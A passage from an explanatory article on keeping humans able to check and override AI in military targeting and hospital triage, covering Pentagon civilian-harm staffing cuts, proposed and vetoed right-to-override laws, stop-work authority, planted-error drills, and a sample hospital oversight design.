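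That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary separately proposed to abolish or greatly reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which supports the specialists. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision as of April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. Its steering committee had not met since December 2024, many staff had left, and the Army had stopped paying for a shared database and for red-team instructors. An official at one combatant command said the command had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, almost a year before Minab.

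No one has had to justify ending the programme, because no one formally decided to end it. Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre, so a legal duty evidently doesn't protect independent staff if their superiors can leave posts empty. There were other problems besides the cuts. More than a dozen parts of the department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to assign responsibility for each action.

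The DoD Inspector General asked the Pentagon for a plan to comply with the law. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one, and the Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal requirements. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the department unable to meet those requirements, The Intercept (2026) reported.

The centre's former head of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to an earlier article in The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes concerns about the inspector general's political independence, since the administration had dismissed the previous one and had ties to the successor.

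Military officials told the inspector general that hitting the wrong target also wastes munitions and takes staff away from other work. Independent checks can therefore help a commander who cares mainly about winning.

### A right to override without reprisal

Reviewing logs afterwards doesn't help a nurse at the moment she has to refuse an instruction. Some dangerous industries deal with this through stop-work authority. US rules for offshore oil and gas give everyone on a facility the authority to stop work that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Only the person with ultimate authority over the work can restart it, and someone must record that decision in writing. Workers can therefore stop quickly, and a senior person is responsible for any restart.

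The authority to stop work helps only people who recognise the danger. Company policy gave workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig that authority, but in 2010 the crew misread a pressure test and carried on, and the rig exploded.

In medicine, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would create something similar by letting health professionals override an AI output when they judged this appropriate for the patient, and barring employers from punishing them for it. The ban would cover dismissal, bad performance reviews and more burdensome schedules, so it might have helped the doctor whose colleague lost shifts after several overrides. The bill would also protect licensed staff who make coverage decisions for health plans, including a nurse who approves more days than nH Predict suggests. Each employer would need a committee on its AI tools with at least as many non-managers as managers.

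California's legislature passed its own version, AB 2575. The bill would have banned retaliation based "solely" on a worker's decision to override or rely on the software, according to the legislature's analysis of an earlier draft. It would also have stopped suppliers and hospitals from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the output. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026 and signed two weaker measures, as Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains.

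| Measure | What it does for someone who overrides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (federal) | Bans punishment, with fines of up to $76,987, or $769,870 for repeat violations | In committee since October 2025 |
| AB 2575 (California) | Would have banned retaliation | Vetoed |
| AB 1979 (California) | Requires reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement | In force from 1 January 2027 |
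| SB 947 (California) | Bars employers from disciplining staff on software output alone | In force from 1 July 2027 |

LegiScan's tracking page, *Right to Override Act* (2025), listed no action on the federal bill after its referral to committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

Hospitals objected that AB 2575 would shield clinicians who overrode good advice from software and harmed a patient. Liz Ortega, who wrote the bill, replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care, according to Capitol Weekly. The hospitals' concern is reasonable if a law removes every consequence for overriding, because a doctor who can be blamed only for following the software is safest overriding it at the slightest doubt. AB 2575 reduced this problem by also protecting people who relied on the software.

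Newsom objected on more practical grounds, saying that the "solely based on" test was unworkable and that the labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The federal bill has a similar weakness because it sends retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor. A panel of clinicians could decide whether an override was reasonable given the information available at the time, and the labour agency could then decide whether the employer had retaliated.

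Protection can also conflict with good record-keeping. The federal bill would generally forbid employers from sharing data on how often a particular clinician overrides the software. That would prevent a manager from circulating a list of the nurses who override it most. Depending on how courts interpret "sharing", it might also keep a safety officer from finding a nurse who has noticed a fault.

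### Drills and planted errors

An organisation can keep logs, appoint independent officers and protect staff who stop the system, and still not know whether anyone can stop it in practice. Anna Mysyshyn told Congress that tests of military AI should use realistic time pressure and examine whether operators can interrupt the system. A hospital could switch off its triage score for an hour at night and time how long staff take to rank patients themselves. Many hospitals already rehearse for electronic record failures.

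Planted errors test whether people notice a problem. Airports have used this method for more than twenty years. Software adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Planting more errors makes the measured catch rate more precise. If nurses catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. But people find common errors more easily than rare ones, so planting many at once may make the test overstate how many real errors they catch.

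### Whether more stops cost too much

These arrangements take time, and delay can also do harm. If a sepsis alert prevents one death a month, halting it for a month because of a false alarm leads to about one more death. An air-defence crew that waits for a second opinion may not survive the attack. A strike on a fixed building can usually wait for a new image, so delay does much less harm there.

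Checking every AI output is also a poor use of people's time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had graded, about 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades and the AI's known weaknesses.

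A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argued that AI could help people concentrate in this way. The article accepts that Western armed forces can't keep their current form of oversight and operate at the speed they want. It proposes using AI as a "live red team" that continuously tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Software could also remind a commander of similar past strikes or an ally's concerns. People would still decide whether a lawful strike was wise, for example when it might end secret ceasefire talks.

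In the earlier example, 20 analysts had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. If a red-team program flags 50 and the analysts review only those, they have almost five hours for each. But the other 950 get no human review, so the program has to flag the right ones. At Minab, a program that read only the database entry would probably not have flagged the school.

The article makes an argument but reports no test results. The nearest evidence is the trial in which doctors made better diagnoses when they could see how three other language models rated ChatGPT's advice. The article also acknowledges that software can determine which options a commander sees, and that questioning its reasoning may use up the time it saves. An automated critic seems worth adding if it uses separate data and can only send a target back for review. Letting the critic's approval replace a person's would be much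 riskier.

### How one hospital could combine these measures

Suppose the hospital in the emergency-room case still uses the software that ranks head scans by their probability of bleeding. Any doctor or nurse can now move a patient up the queue immediately by choosing a reason from a short list. Moving a patient below the software's suggested position requires a second clinician. Managers see only override totals, and a panel of clinicians reviews any override that may have harmed a patient.

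The hospital appoints a clinical safety officer who reports to the board and not to the manager responsible for waiting times. Supplier warnings go directly to this officer, so a notice about thin bleeds in older patients can't get stuck in the purchasing office. The officer can halt the software for up to 72 hours without permission, and must halt it if it gives low scores to more than two confirmed bleeds in four weeks. Only the board's safety committee can restart the software early or extend the halt, and the committee must record its reasons.

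If the hospital does 40 head scans a day and staff override 10% of the scores, the officer reads 28 overrides each week. The officer also reads 28 randomly chosen cases in which staff accepted the score, since these may contain errors everyone missed. At five minutes each, the 56 cases take just under five hours a week. If several overrides involve patients over 65, the officer can stop using the score for that group and leave it on for everyone else.

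Every three months, doctors work through a simulated queue with 25 planted wrong scores. Twice a year, the hospital turns the software off for an hour at two in the morning. It also sends a test message through the "request review" button to check whether anyone answers.

A small hospital could share an officer with neighbouring hospitals. Shared or not, the officer needs a fixed term and a budget that managers can't quietly withdraw. The board should have to vote in public to cut the post, which nobody at the Pentagon had to do.
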